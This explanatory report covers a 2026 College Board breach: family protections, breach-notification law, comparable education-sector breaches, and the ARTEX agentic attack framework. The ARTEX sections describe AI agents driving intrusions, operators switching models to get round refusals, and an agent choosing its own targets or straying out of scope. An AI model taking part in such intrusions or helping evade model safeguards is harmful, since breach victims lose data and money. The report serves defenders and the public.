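A parent can request a freeze for a child under 16. Without one, fraud against the child might go unnoticed for years. The credit company creates a record for the child, if there isn't one already, and freezes it. The parent has to prove their own identity, the child's identity and their relationship, usually with documents such as a birth certificate. At 16 or 17, young people can make the request themselves. Nadia would request her own freeze, and her mother would request one for Nadia's brother if he is under 16.

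A credit freeze does not prevent false tax returns, because the IRS does not check credit before paying a refund. To prevent them, the IRS offers an Identity Protection PIN, a six-digit number known only to the taxpayer and the IRS. If someone files electronically under a protected Social Security number without the right PIN, the IRS rejects the return, even if the filer has a full copy of last year's return. Each PIN lasts for one calendar year.

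Families may have to wait a few weeks for a PIN. The IRS usually closes its online PIN service from mid-November until January, so the Brandts would need to apply when it reopens, ideally before the filing season begins. Parents can also get PINs for their dependants by appointment or, if their income is below a limit, by sending in a form. The FTC suggests filing early, because the IRS will normally reject a second electronic return under the same Social Security number. This is less reliable than a PIN, because the criminal may file first.

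Neither measure protects an existing bank account. A federal tax return shows the family's account number if the family chose direct deposit for its refund, and Marcelo and Gecker listed bank statements among the records the CSS Profile calls for. Parents can turn on withdrawal alerts now, and ask the bank for a new account number if they learn that the vendor lost their file.

It makes sense for anyone who has submitted a CSS Profile or uploaded documents to IDOC to freeze their credit without waiting for a letter. This includes families who filed in earlier years, because the vendor may still have their files. This breach gives people who have only taken the SAT much less reason to do so.

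### Who must notify whom

Each US state has its own law on when families must be told about a breach, and there is no single federal law. A state's law generally protects its residents wherever the organisation is based. College Board is based in New York but has users in every state, so it may have to comply with dozens of these laws. The main duties that could apply are below, with California and Texas as examples of other states.

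| Rule | Who must notify | Whom they must notify | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York General Business Law, section 899-aa | A company holding data that another organisation owns | The owner of the data | Immediately after discovery |
| The same New York law | The owner of the data | Affected New Yorkers, the attorney general and other state agencies | 30 days after discovery |
| California's breach law | The owner of the data | Affected Californians | 30 days after discovery |
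| Texas's breach law | The owner of the data | Affected Texans | 60 days after determining that a breach occurred |
| New York Education Law, section 2-d, and its regulations | A contractor holding student data for a school | The school or district | Seven days after discovery |
| Federal Safeguards Rule | A financial institution | The FTC, if the breach involves at least 500 people | 30 days after discovery |

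So, assuming College Board counts as the owner of the aid files, the vendor would have to tell College Board, which would have to tell the families. Nadia might never get a letter from the vendor.

New York's general law covers sensitive combinations of data, such as a name with a Social Security number, or an email address with a password that opens an online account. A name and an email address alone do not trigger it. College Board may therefore have no duty under this law to notify people if the intruders saw only their basic details, though it says it will email everyone whose account was affected. It might have a duty to notify people whose passwords an intruder succeeded in resetting, because the intruder would then have had both the email address and a working password.

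Since 2019, New York's law has also covered data that an intruder could only look at, so a company can't avoid notifying people just because it found no sign that anyone copied their files.

The 30-day limit dates from a December 2024 amendment, which also removed a provision that let organisations take extra time to determine a breach's scope. They can still delay if law enforcement needs them to. College Board was discussing the vendor's breach with reporters by 28 November, and 30 days from then is 28 December. College Board might argue that the period starts only when someone establishes that the breach involved Social Security numbers or similar data. Either way, a family that had heard nothing by early December could not conclude that its file was safe.

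The Safeguards Rule, which the FTC enforces, requires financial institutions to protect their customers' information. The US Department of Education also requires colleges that take part in federal student aid to follow it. Among other things, colleges must choose service providers that can protect the data and require them by contract to do so. Colleges therefore have their own reason to question College Board closely about how it protects data.

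It is less clear whether the rule binds College Board directly. The FTC has limited authority over nonprofits, and an organisation that collects aid forms for colleges is not obviously a financial institution. The rule may be more likely to cover the vendor, if the vendor is a commercial company that processes financial data. Even where it applies, the rule requires an organisation to notify the FTC, not each family.

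### The attorney general and the courts

New York's attorney general enforces the state's notification law and has taken action against College Board before. In February 2024, College Board agreed to pay $750,000 to settle an investigation by the attorney general, Letitia James, and the state's Education Department. They found that College Board had collected personal information from students who took the PSAT, SAT and AP exams at school, and had licensed it to colleges and scholarship programmes for recruitment. In 2019 alone, it licensed the data of more than 237,000 New York students. Section 2-d of the state's Education Law forbids contractors to use data from schools commercially.

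That case concerned data that College Board had chosen to share, so it reveals little about how well the organisation protects its systems from intruders. The case might make the attorney general more inclined to look closely this time. But for failure to notify people, New York can seek only $20 per missing notice, capped at $250,000, which is very little for an organisation with revenue of more than a billion dollars.

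College Board's page of 2 December mentions federal law enforcement but no state investigation or lawsuit. Lawsuits often follow breaches like this within weeks. New York's companion law on data security leaves enforcement to the attorney general, so families who sue tend to rely on older legal claims such as negligence and breach of contract.

According to Law360's *EdTech Provider Kaplan Must Face Trimmed Data Breach Suit*, a federal judge in Florida allowed negligence and contract claims to proceed over a 2025 breach at Kaplan, an online education provider. The judge blocked, for now, claims of unjust enrichment and claims under California's privacy law. The ruling doesn't mean that Kaplan was negligent, because at this stage a judge decides only whether the claims would be legally valid if the alleged facts were true. It also doesn't bind a court in New York. But families who lose money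 or time because of the College Board breach have good reason to keep a record of those losses.

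## How have other education companies been breached?

Since December 2024, intruders have broken into at least seven other large education companies and nonprofits. The table compares five of these breaches with College Board's, as of 5 December 2026. Of the six organisations, only College Board appears to have publicly blamed AI tools.

| Organisation | Intruders' access | Reported way in | Data | People affected |
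|---|---|---|---|---|
| PowerSchool (school records) | December 2024 | Stolen login | Student and teacher records | About 62 million students and 9.5 million teachers |
| Kaplan (test preparation) | 30 October to 18 November 2025 | Not disclosed | Names, Social Security numbers, driver's licence numbers | About 1.4 million |
| Instructure (the Canvas course website) | Late April to 7 May 2026 | Vulnerabilities exploited through a free teacher account | Names, email addresses, student ID numbers, messages | No confirmed total |
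| ETS (California's state tests) | 22 May to 18 September 2026 | Stolen login | Names, addresses, dates of birth, disability status | About 7 million recent students, plus some earlier ones |
| Turnitin (plagiarism detection) | 1 October to 23 November 2026 | Vulnerabilities | Names and email addresses | No figure yet |
| College Board | Start not known | Vulnerability in a sign-up page | Names and email addresses; effect on aid data under investigation | No figure yet |

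### How Kaplan's count grew

Press reports gave at least four figures for the Kaplan breach. The lowest, in teiss' *Cyber attack on Kaplan systems impacted about 20000 individuals*, covered only the 19,075 victims in Maine. BeyondMachines' *Kaplan North America Reports Data Breach Impacting Nearly 195,000 Individuals* (2026) added those in Texas and Rhode Island. Greig, in *Education company Kaplan reports data breach impacting more than 230,000*, reached 230,941 by adding up the numbers from states that publish them. The article's figures for Maine, South Carolina, Texas and New Hampshire account for nearly all of that total, so the total seems to leave out the 2,045 people in Rhode Island.

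The fourth figure, about 1.4 million people, is much larger. Kaplan reported it to regulators in Oregon in March 2026, according to *Kaplan Data Breach* (2026), a page on the legal news site ClassAction.org. Paubox's *Education company Kaplan reports breach impacting 1.4 million* explains that these people live in several states, not just Oregon.

The intruders had lost access in November, and Kaplan had finished reviewing the stolen files on 21 February, so the breach itself did not grow between the reports. The figure of 230,941 was a partial count, about a sixth of the later total, and three quarters of it came from Texas. If Texas had not published its numbers, the count would have been below 60,000.

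The total is also larger than the 1.2 million students Greig gives for Kaplan's test preparation business, so the files probably included former students or people who used Kaplan's other services.

Kaplan took 95 days from the end of the intrusion to establish whose information was in the files. If College Board's vendor took as long, counting from 27 November, it would finish in early March 2027. The first numbers families see may well come from a single state's website before then, and are best read as minimums. College Board's count could also grow if investigators find more accounts that the intruders opened.

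### Other totals

The largest number reported for any of these breaches came from ShinyHunters, the criminal group that attacked Canvas. It claimed to have data on 275 million people at nearly 9,000 institutions, according to the security news site Krebs on Security (2026). The number of institutions is plausible, since Trend Micro's *What Is the Instructure Canvas Breach* gives it as 8,809. But Canvas has only a little over 30 million active users, according to teiss' *Instructure pays ransom after second Canvas cyberattack threatened data leak*.

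Part of the difference could come from old accounts and from people with accounts at more than one institution. The group was also demanding a ransom, so it had a reason to exaggerate. Treating 275 million as a count of people would be a mistake until Instructure or a regulator confirms the figure.

California could estimate fairly quickly how many students the breach at ETS (Educational Testing Service) affected, probably because the stolen files covered whole school rolls. ETS discovered the theft on 25 September, and the state announced it on 16 October. Officials said the files covered all 7 million students enrolled over the past three school years, according to Inland News Today's *Hack exposes data on millions of California students* (2026). That figure is higher than the 5.7 million enrolled in 2025 because some students leave and others start each year.

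The true total is probably higher still. Greig (2026) reported in *California warns all public school students of data stolen in contractor breach* that the breach also affected former students, some now in their thirties, who had left a California school since 2006 without confirming a transfer.

Turnitin has not said how many users were affected. Its first letter to customers, on 23 November, did not give the dates of the intrusion or the types of data involved. The *Letter from Turnitin CEO Chris Caren to customers on 30 November 2026* (Caren, 2026) gave both, and in it Caren promised each affected institution its own details by 14 December. He wrote that the exposed names and email addresses belonged to "a subset of users". Turnitin serves about 71 million students in total, according to Nexo Causal's *Turnitin confirma que atacantes acessaram sistemas de detecção de plágio* (2026), a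 Brazilian summary of a BleepingComputer article.

The number of people affected by a breach is a poor guide to the harm. Kaplan's breach affected the fewest people of those with available totals, but the files contained Social Security numbers. If College Board's vendor lost tax returns, Kaplan's breach is probably the closest comparison.

The ETS files recorded children's disabilities and their eligibility under McKinney-Vento, the federal law on education for homeless children, but contained no Social Security numbers, financial account details or information about parents. Few families would want strangers to have the disability and homelessness records, and a credit freeze does not protect against their misuse. Canvas messages may be similarly private. Trend Micro notes that students use Canvas to request medical accommodations and write to advisers, so a criminal could quote a real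 conversation in a fraudulent email.

### One company, thousands of schools

These breaches were so large because many schools had given their records to the same company. LAist's *California colleges went big on online learning tools. Then the worst happened* reported that every California State University campus and all 116 of the state's community colleges use Canvas. When Instructure took the site offline on 7 May, probably hundreds of thousands of people in California lost access. Colleges that rely on the CSS Profile had a similar problem in November, when the College Board's outage interrupted aid applications to all of them.

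The security company SOCRadar lists two more breaches in the spring of 2026, at Infinite Campus and the publisher McGraw-Hill. Infinite Campus's student records system covers 11 million students in 46 states. At McGraw-Hill, the attackers obtained 13.5 million email addresses. A student who went to a public school in California, prepared for the SAT with Kaplan and now submits essays through Canvas and Turnitin could have had data exposed four times before the College Board breach.

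Schools would not necessarily be safer running their own systems, because a shared system is safer on average if the company's security is better than a typical school's. As an invented example, suppose that 1,000 schools with 1,000 students each run their own systems, and that each has a 2% chance of a breach in a given year. On average, there would be 20 breaches a year, exposing 20,000 students. If one company held all the records and also had a 2% chance of a breach, the average would still be 20,000 students a year, but a single breach would expose all one million students about once every 50 years.

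A large company may well have better security than a small district, since it can pay for security staff that the district cannot afford. Districts also suffer attacks. Greig mentions one on a large Connecticut school district the same weekend College Board was issuing its statements.

However, a store of a million records attracts more determined criminals than a store of a thousand, so the company needs much better protection to have the same 2% chance of a breach. Schools also have few ways to check whether it has that protection. The law firm Reed Smith argues that most institutions using Canvas had no part in its security design and cannot independently audit Instructure's systems. The Safeguards Rule requires colleges to choose secure providers, but they usually have to take a company's answers on trust.

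The company may also negotiate with the criminals on behalf of all its customers. PowerSchool paid a ransom to have the stolen data deleted, but individual districts later received extortion demands, according to Education Week (2026). Instructure's *Security Incident Update & FAQs* (2026) announced on 11 May that the company had "reached an agreement" with the intruder and that the data "was returned". Malwarebytes' *Stolen Canvas data was “returned” after hacker agreement, Instructure says* questions what this can mean. Someone who returns a digital file can keep a copy, and neither the company nor its customers can verify that no copy exists.

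College Board said in November that no attacker had contacted it. This is not especially unusual or reassuring, because no group had claimed the Kaplan or ETS breaches either when Greig reported on them, and both organisations had confirmed that the intruders copied files.

### How much skill the breaches took

At least two of the five breaches required no new vulnerability. At ETS, someone used a stolen login to copy files at various times over almost four months, according to Slashdot's *Personal Data for Millions of California Students Stolen in Massive Breach* (2026), which quotes the Los Angeles Times. The files were on a secure file transfer site, which encrypts files in transit but lets anyone with a working login download them. Anton Dahbura, a security expert at Johns Hopkins University, told the newspaper that the main question was why access restrictions and monitoring had not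 stopped the thief.

The PowerSchool breach, the largest of American school records in the table, also involved a stolen login. One student, Matthew Lane, used it to enter a portal for the company's support staff. He was 19 and in his first year of college, studying cybersecurity and computer science, so he was not a complete beginner. He later pleaded guilty and received a four-year prison sentence.

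In December 2021, a hacker entered the network of Illuminate Education, a school software company, using the login of an employee who had left years earlier. Insurance Journal's *California Gets $3.2M Settlement From Software Company for Breached Student Data* (2025) describes how the hacker then created new logins and spent several days stealing and deleting data. The breach affected 3 million students in California. It happened almost a year before ChatGPT's release, so AI agents can't have been involved.

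Breaching Canvas took more work. The attackers used one of Instructure's Free-For-Teacher accounts and exploited a vulnerability connected to support tickets. On 7 May they used a second vulnerability to put extortion messages on the login pages of about 330 institutions. Instructure (2026) wrote in a fact sheet that monitoring it had added after the first attack let it stop the second within about ten minutes, before the intruders could take more data. Weak monitoring may therefore explain the thief's long access at ETS better than skill does.

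The Canvas breach most closely resembles College Board's account of its own. In both, the intruders reportedly started from a part of the website meant for teachers but open to strangers. ShinyHunters, an experienced group, found two usable vulnerabilities in Canvas within about two weeks, with no reported help from AI. A break-in of this kind is therefore not enough by itself to suggest that the attackers used AI, though AI tools might let less experienced people do the same thing, or do it faster.

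The lack of reported AI use is weaker evidence that attackers did not use AI in the 2026 breaches than in Illuminate's. Investigators may not have looked for it, and an attacker who asks a chatbot for help writing code may leave no trace on the victim's servers. ARTEX, the tool that College Board suspects, can be ruled out more firmly in most cases because it was not published until summer 2026, after the PowerSchool, Kaplan and Canvas breaches and after the thefts from ETS had begun.

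Turnitin's intrusion is the only one of the five that started after ARTEX was available. The intruders exploited vulnerabilities, as intruders reportedly did at College Board, and the two organisations disclosed their breaches four days apart. Caren does not mention AI in either letter. On 30 November, *Cybersecurity incidents expose College Board, Turnitin user data* (Merod, 2026) said it was unclear whether the incidents were related. The timing is only slight evidence that they were, because breaches at Kaplan, Infinite Campus, McGraw-Hill, Instructure and ETS had all come to light earlier in 2026.

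## What is ARTEX and how does it work?

ARTEX is the agentic attack framework that College Board suspects the intruders used. Because it has no AI model of its own, it passes a goal to an outside model, runs the security tools that model selects, and sends the results back to it. The main official description is an FBI alert of 13 November, *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026). Much of the other information about ARTEX comes from security companies, which have studied it closely but also sell protection against it.

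### Release and removal

An account called Autumn-27 published ARTEX on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. The FBI and The Hacker News' *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using Autonomous AI to Attack Government* (2026) date the release to July 2026, but Greig's *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at 'machine speed'* (2026) gives August. July is probably right, because the FBI estimates that ARTEX collected 1,500 to 2,000 stars, which are GitHub's bookmarks, within ten weeks, and the developer took the project down on 8 October, ten weeks after 30 July. The August date may come from the FBI's alert, which traces malicious use of the tool back to at least that month.

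The Wall Street Journal identified ARTEX's developer as Li Puhua, a Chinese cybersecurity engineer, according to Greig. In a statement on 8 October, the developer said that malicious actors had abused the tool and denied responsibility for their crimes. The developer also said that ARTEX was meant for authorised tests, only on systems that the owner had agreed to let testers attack. Future versions would be closed source, so outsiders could not see their code, according to The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026).

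But it is very hard to withdraw open-source software. Anyone who has downloaded the code can keep it, change it and publish the new version, called a fork. An English translation of ARTEX appeared on the day the original came down. By 24 November it had more than 6,900 forks and nearly 18,500 stars, roughly ten times as many stars as the FBI's estimate for the original. Many of the people who starred or forked it were probably just curious and never ran it, but criminals are certainly using some copies. TechRadar's *AntiFox AI agents hijacked by hackers to carry out theft* reported on 12 November that attackers were using a fork called AntiFox to search for passwords and keys and break into Amazon cloud accounts.

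There is also a paid version, ARTEX PRO. The FBI calls it commercial, while The Hacker News lists it among the renamed forks, so someone other than the original developer may be selling it. The security company ReversingLabs has analysed 184 builds from 11 forks. When College Board's spokesperson said early findings pointed to ARTEX, he could have meant any of these versions.

The original ARTEX had been gone for seven weeks when College Board's users noticed the password resets, but anyone who wanted a copy would probably still have been able to find one easily.

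ARTEX is different from the similarly named ARTEMIS, which Lin, Jones and colleagues developed at Stanford University for research. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025) describes ARTEMIS.

### How the loop works

The person running ARTEX (usually called the operator) controls it from a web page called the console. The operator types a goal in ordinary words. A language model splits the goal into tasks, and specialised agents carry them out with security tools, many of which long predate language models. The agents return their findings as text, which the model reads to choose the next tasks. This repeats until the agents reach the goal or the operator stops them.

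Suppose a hotel chain hires a tester, who asks an agentic framework to find out whether an outsider could read guests' bookings. The framework's model first has an agent list the chain's websites. The agent returns forty addresses, including an old site for travel agents that the chain had forgotten. The model sends another agent to look at that site, which rejects the agent's request with an error message about a missing booking number.

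A traditional scanner works through a fixed list of checks, so it would probably record the error and move on. A language model can interpret the message and have the agent try again with a booking number. If the site then shows a stranger's booking without requiring a login, the tester has found a vulnerability that the scanner missed.

The FBI describes much the same behaviour in real attacks. According to its 5 December announcement, *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), typical signs of AI agents are fast decisions, quick changes to failed requests, and the use of newly discovered credentials, such as passwords and keys. "Super intelligence" in the title just means artificial intelligence, because a Trump administration executive order tells agencies to use the first term in place of the second, as Skinner (2026) explains in *FBI issues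 new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*.

Attackers were using language models before ARTEX, but they did more of the work by hand. They would ask a chatbot for code, run it, and paste the error message back into the chat. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) describes a shift from this basic prompting to agentic workflows. With a framework such as ARTEX, the operator no longer has to copy code and error messages back and forth, and can run the process against many organisations at the same time.

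### From reconnaissance to data theft

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) believes these frameworks change the pace of attacks but not the techniques, according to The Hacker News's summary of its alert. The FBI's stage-by-stage description of ARTEX mostly supports this.

During reconnaissance, intruders find out which systems an organisation has and which ones outsiders can reach. A large organisation may have hundreds. Human attackers have limited time and tend to concentrate on the obvious ones, but agents can look at them all. The FBI says ARTEX is particularly good at finding systems that get little attention from security staff, such as supplier portals, employee applications and old services. In one case, ARTEX sent more than 500 requests to a site in search of hidden pages. Ordinary scanners have done that for decades, but ARTEX's model also selects which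 results to follow up.

The next stage is getting in. The FBI lists about fifteen ways ARTEX has done this, and most exploit familiar mistakes, such as weak administrator passwords, passwords left in a website's code, pages that fail to check for a login, and web addresses where changing a digit brings up another customer's invoice. A skilled person could exploit any of these, but agents can try all of them on every page, and can try a password found in one place everywhere else within minutes. This makes combinations of small mistakes more dangerous. For example, a company may reasonably put off fixing a page that reveals staff usernames and replacing a few weak passwords, without noticing that the two together let an attacker log in.

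Intruders then want a second way in if someone closes the first. According to the FBI, ARTEX has installed hidden programs on servers, added new credentials to existing applications, and taken over accounts by resetting their passwords. The password resets resemble what College Board's users reported, but people who break into accounts by hand also reset passwords. At this stage, automation mainly gives defenders less time, because an intruder can create several ways back in within minutes and is then much harder to remove.

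An ordinary user's account often gives intruders too little access, so they look for a way to gain an administrator's powers. This used to take a lot of expertise, because each cloud service and operating system has its own rules about who can do what. When ARTEX agents obtained keys to a cloud service, they ran checks that took less than a second to determine what each key permitted, whereas a person new to the service might need an afternoon with the documentation. The FBI says the framework lets people with "minimal technical expertise" run complex attacks. The framework probably helps them most at this stage.

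Once inside a network, intruders explore it and try to move to more important machines. In one intrusion, agents catalogued more than 110,000 entries in an organisation's directory, which records its users and computers. A person would not read a list that long in full, but a language model can search it for the few entries worth pursuing. The agents also tried several methods of reaching the servers that control the network, but security software blocked them automatically, so their speed was little help.

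The last stage is data theft. Copying files has never taken much skill, but finding the valuable ones among thousands of databases and folders is often slower. A language model can probably speed up this search, since it can use column names, in almost any language, to identify the table that holds customers' personal details. The FBI cites attacks on South Korean financial institutions in which intruders took the personal information of about 67,000 people.

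ARTEX generates a lot of traffic, which may well set off alarms, but the FBI warns that an attack can be over before the defenders organise a response.

### Why it works with any model

ARTEX sends its model the goal and the latest results as text, and the model replies with its choice of the next step. Most modern language models can do this, so an operator can switch models without rebuilding the framework. The FBI lists Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT, DeepSeek, GLM, Grok and Kimi among the compatible models.

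Chinese models were the most common on the ARTEX systems that attackers controlled, and DeepSeek's Flash models dominated. The FBI attributes this to their balance of capabilities, relatively low cost and lack of observable safeguards against harmful requests when an operator presents the work as penetration testing.

The price of a model matters more to these attackers than to someone chatting with it, because their agents call the model again after almost every result. To use invented numbers, if attacking one organisation takes 5,000 calls, attacking 200 would cost $50,000 at 5 cents a call but $1,000 at a tenth of a cent. An attacker who expects most attacks to fail has good reason to choose the cheaper model even if it is less capable. Some attackers avoid paying at all. According to Greig, Amazon found groups that used ARTEX to steal keys to AI services and then ran their agents on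 the stolen keys.

A safeguard in one company's model therefore does little to stop ARTEX. If a model refuses, the operator can connect another, and some attackers have several ready. Unit 42, the research team at security company Palo Alto Networks, found that an attacker using a different framework relied on DeepSeek but had also configured Qwen, GLM, Kimi and MiniMax. Anyone with suitable hardware can also run an open-weight model on their own computers, where no provider can see the requests or close the account.

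Deciding what a model should refuse is also difficult. The tester working for the hotel chain and a thief who wants the same bookings would write nearly identical requests, and the model cannot reliably check which of them has permission. A model that refused both would be less useful to people who find and fix vulnerabilities.

Safeguards may still help. Those that work well on the most capable models push attackers towards less capable ones, and a company that hosts a model can watch for suspicious patterns across an account's requests. But safeguards help less as the less capable models improve, and they may already help little against attacks that exploit common mistakes.

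### Intrusions in under three hours

The FBI says some intrusions using ARTEX went from initial targeting to privileged access, roughly an administrator's powers, in under three hours. The figure seems to come from Microsoft, which, according to The Hacker News, was describing several attacks by one Chinese state-aligned group on customers of the IT management company ConnectWise.

The figure is a weaker guide to ARTEX in general because the group had taken over the identities that ConnectWise's applications use to sign in to customers' systems, which probably gave it a head start that most attackers lack. The figure also describes the faster cases, not an average, and comes without an estimate of how long the group would have needed by hand. An experienced team with the same stolen access might have been quick by hand too.

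The scale of that attack is also easy to overstate. In the first version of its alert, the FBI wrote that the compromise had "enabled access" to more than 2,250 customers' cloud systems. The version that JC Post reprinted on 19 November in *FBI warning* (2026) refers only to attempted sign-ins. An AI agent can make many attempts with almost no effort, so a large number of attempts is poor evidence of many break-ins.

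### How many copies are running

Many operators leave their consoles visible on the public internet, where researchers can identify them by scanning. Two companies published counts on 5 November. Lake (2026) reported in *ARTEX* that the scanning company Censys had detected 1,465 hosts with exposed copies. Check Point's *Inside ARTEX* (2026) identified 2,557 systems that had hosted ARTEX, of which 1,608 were live and publicly accessible. The FBI's figure of "over 1,600" exposed consoles therefore most likely comes from Check Point, although Greig credits it to Censys.

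The security company Intezer reported the largest count, finding 8,427 ARTEX consoles in internet scanning records from 1 June to 24 November. It first saw 7,596 of them (90%) after the developer removed the original. The Shadowserver Foundation's *Agentic AI Attack Frameworks in the Wild* (2026) provides an independent check, based on daily internet scans for 15 frameworks, including ARTEX.

| Source | Date or period | What it counted | Number |
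|---|---|---|---|
| Lake, for Censys | Published 5 November | Hosts with exposed copies of ARTEX | 1,465 |
| Check Point | Published 5 November | Live, publicly accessible copies of ARTEX | 1,608 |
| The Shadowserver Foundation | 23 November | Exposed copies of 15 frameworks, usually about 70% ARTEX | About 4,200 |
| Intezer, in The Hacker News | Last week of the data, to 24 November | ARTEX consoles online during the week | About 4,200 |
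| Intezer, in The Hacker News | 1 June to 24 November | All ARTEX consoles seen | 8,427 |

The two figures of 4,200 match by coincidence. Shadowserver counted several frameworks on a single day, and ARTEX's share, about 70%, would be a little under 3,000 copies. Intezer counted only ARTEX, over a week. Half of the consoles in Intezer's data stayed reachable for no more than about eight days, so a weekly count will be higher than a daily one. For the same reason, 8,427 is far more than the number running at any one time.

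Removing the original did not stop ARTEX from spreading. Intezer saw fewer than 10 new consoles a week in August and between 900 and 1,300 a week after 8 October. It is less clear whether the removal made things worse, as the headline about the "new consoles" might suggest, because the rise had already begun. About 831 consoles had appeared by 8 October, nearly all since the end of August, or well over 100 a week. News of the first attacks would probably have attracted more users even if the original had stayed online.

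These numbers don't measure attacks. Security researchers and penetration testers also run consoles, and a company may install ARTEX briefly to test its defences against it. Intezer counted network addresses, so an operator who moves to a new server is counted twice. But one console can attack many organisations, and careful attackers hide their consoles from scanners behind a firewall.

Two findings give a rough idea of how many consoles belong to attackers. TechRadar's *Hundreds of copies of Chinese-made ARTEX hacking tools leaked online* reports that at least a tenth of the copies Censys found were alongside other malicious tools. Between 9 and 23 November, Shadowserver's honeypots, which are decoy computers that record attacks, received traffic from just over 80 addresses that were running one of the frameworks, or about 2% of the 4,200 it found on 23 November. The true share of attackers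 could be much higher, because an attacker who has chosen particular victims has no reason to touch a decoy, and many attackers send their traffic through other computers.

The consoles also provide little evidence of where the operators are. About 80% of those with a readable title had a Chinese interface, 19% an English one and 1% a Korean one. But the original interface was in Chinese, and people often install software without translating it.

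### How much people still do

Greig quotes Amazon's head of information security, CJ Moses, as saying that operations with frameworks like ARTEX "run with minimal human intervention". Check Point, which saw inside some operators' consoles, found that attackers could set a goal and leave the agents to pursue it, often with very little human involvement. The FBI used the phrase "largely automated cyberattacks" in its December announcement. The Hacker News, reporting on the announcement, added its own qualification that people had picked the targets and supervised the agents in the campaigns known up to then.

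These accounts can be reconciled because Amazon and Check Point are describing the many small steps in an attack, while The Hacker News is describing the few large decisions. Suppose an operator picks ten organisations, writes a goal for each and checks on each one's progress twice in one day, while the agents take 20,000 actions. The operator has made about forty decisions, so the attack is more than 99% automated if every step counts equally. But a person still decided whom to attack, what to look for and when to stop.

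In at least one case, an AI agent made one of the larger decisions, choosing which software product to attack. The attacker in that campaign, which Unit 42 investigated, used DeepSeek with a framework called Hermes Agent, not ARTEX. *An AI ran a cyberattack campaign on its own*, a summary from the University of Texas at Austin's RSOC, describes how the operator sent a single instruction and the agent found few usable targets among installations of one product. The agent then compared alternatives by how serious their flaws were and how many organisations used them, and switched to another product. However, Unit 42 attributes the campaign's confirmed impact to manual exploitation, so a person seems to have carried out the attacks that worked.

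ARTEX can also stray by mistake from the target its operator chose. In *ARTEX, go hack yourself*, Joensen (2026) ran it with a GLM model against the website of his own firm, Baldur Security. He writes that ARTEX plans and carries out an entire attack by itself, but in his tests it soon began to consider companies that looked like the target and were well outside the permitted scope. A hired tester could break the law by accident this way, while a criminal would mostly waste money, though the mistake might occasionally lead to a valuable target.

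The FBI warns that agents can map which organisations trust each other and use a weaker supplier to reach a larger one. If the intruders used ARTEX, they may have named only College Board or only the vendor as their target, and the agents may have found the other on their own. In that case, a link between the two breaches would not show that anyone had planned to attack both.

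## What was ARTEX used for before this breach?

Attackers had been using ARTEX for at least three months when College Board's users noticed the password resets. They had stolen keys to AI models and the data of bank customers in South Korea, and had broken into a backup service to reach its customers. Several unrelated groups and individuals were responsible. McCarthy and Ramati (2026), who work for the Google-owned cloud security company Wiz, warn in *Agentic Attacks in the Wild* against treating attacks with ARTEX as a single campaign.

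### The cases ranked by evidence

The table ranks nine cases by how strong the evidence is that the attackers used ARTEX. The ranking does not reflect how well the attackers have been identified. The strongest evidence is a copy of ARTEX on an attacker's server. Records from a victim or a decoy are somewhat weaker because they contain only the attacker's traffic, which another tool might have produced. A passing remark in the press is the weakest because it includes no evidence that readers can check.

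| Case (2026) | Date | Result | Suspected actor | Evidence of ARTEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korean financial firms | Late September to early October | Theft of about 67,000 people's personal data | A Chinese speaker after money | ARTEX and its settings on the attacker's servers |
| ConnectWise Cloud Backup | October | Attempted sign-ins to more than 2,250 customers' systems | Storm-0940, a group aligned with the Chinese state | Microsoft's investigation; Wiz saw the group try ARTEX elsewhere |
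| Keys to AI models | Reported 13 November | Theft of keys, which then powered further attacks | Several groups with links to China | Recordings from Amazon's decoy servers |
| "ARTEX-Harvester" | Late October to mid-November | Activity at more than a dozen organisations, with at least one serious intrusion | Unknown | Labels and task numbers that the agents left behind |
| VAPOR PANDA espionage | Reported 29 October | Attacks on several high-value targets | A group that CrowdStrike links to China | CrowdStrike's investigation |
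| Cryptocurrency exchanges | Reported 13 November | Attempts to pass identity checks | Probably a group with links to China | Amazon's statement |
| Japanese companies | By 22 October | Attacks on financial institutions | Not named | Press reports |
| European Commission | By 30 November | A cyberattack involving AI | Not named | One ambiguous sentence in the press |
| CIA | November | "Targeted", with no reported breach | Not named | One press remark without a source |

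The second, third and fourth cases are close, and someone who trusts decoy recordings more than a company's own assessment could reasonably rank Amazon's case above ConnectWise's.

### The South Korean banks

*Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks* (Coker, 2026) reports that CrowdStrike, a US security company, traced all the South Korean attacks to one network address. The server at that address was running ARTEX. It also had a folder, open to anyone on the internet, with instructions in Chinese for a language model on how to carry out penetration tests. The instructions mentioned a second server, in Hong Kong, where CrowdStrike found ARTEX configuration files and records of the attacker's sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent.

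This evidence is about as strong as investigators can get without an arrest. CrowdStrike could see that the attacker's copy of ARTEX relied on a DeepSeek Flash model and that the attacker used the framework mainly to find vulnerabilities and break into particular services. Attackers sometimes plant false clues, but this one also left behind a request for help finding groups that trade in Korean data, which an attacker would probably not want investigators to read.

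Press reports say the attacker asked Claude for that help. But at least some of the Claude Code sessions ran on other companies' models, GLM and Grok, so it is less certain that Claude provided it.

Nearly all the known losses came from two banks. Shinhan Bank reported a breach affecting about 25,000 people, and Yegaram Savings Bank reported one affecting about 40,000. KB Kookmin Bank put its figure at 119, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *CrowdStrike links South Korean bank breaches to AI tools*. Together, the three banks account for just over 65,000 of the FBI's total of about 67,000. Yet South Korean police opened an investigation covering seven firms, and Reuters counted at least nine targeted banks. Most of the targets therefore seem to have lost little or nothing, unless some have yet to find or report their losses.

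Much less is known about the attacker than about the tool. CrowdStrike's *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026) does not link the attacks to any known group. CrowdStrike had moderate confidence that the attacker speaks Chinese and wanted money. In one session, the user asked for a CV for a 26-year-old living in Guangdong, in southern China, but a date of birth given earlier did not match that age. When Reuters called a phone number from the report, the man who answered said he knew nothing about the matter.

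Coker writes that CrowdStrike thought personal details in one session likely belonged to the attacker, while Stanciuc emphasises that the company could not firmly link the two. Stanciuc's caution seems right, because people write CVs for friends and thieves invent identities. As of 8 October, the authorities had not named or charged anyone.

### ConnectWise and its customers

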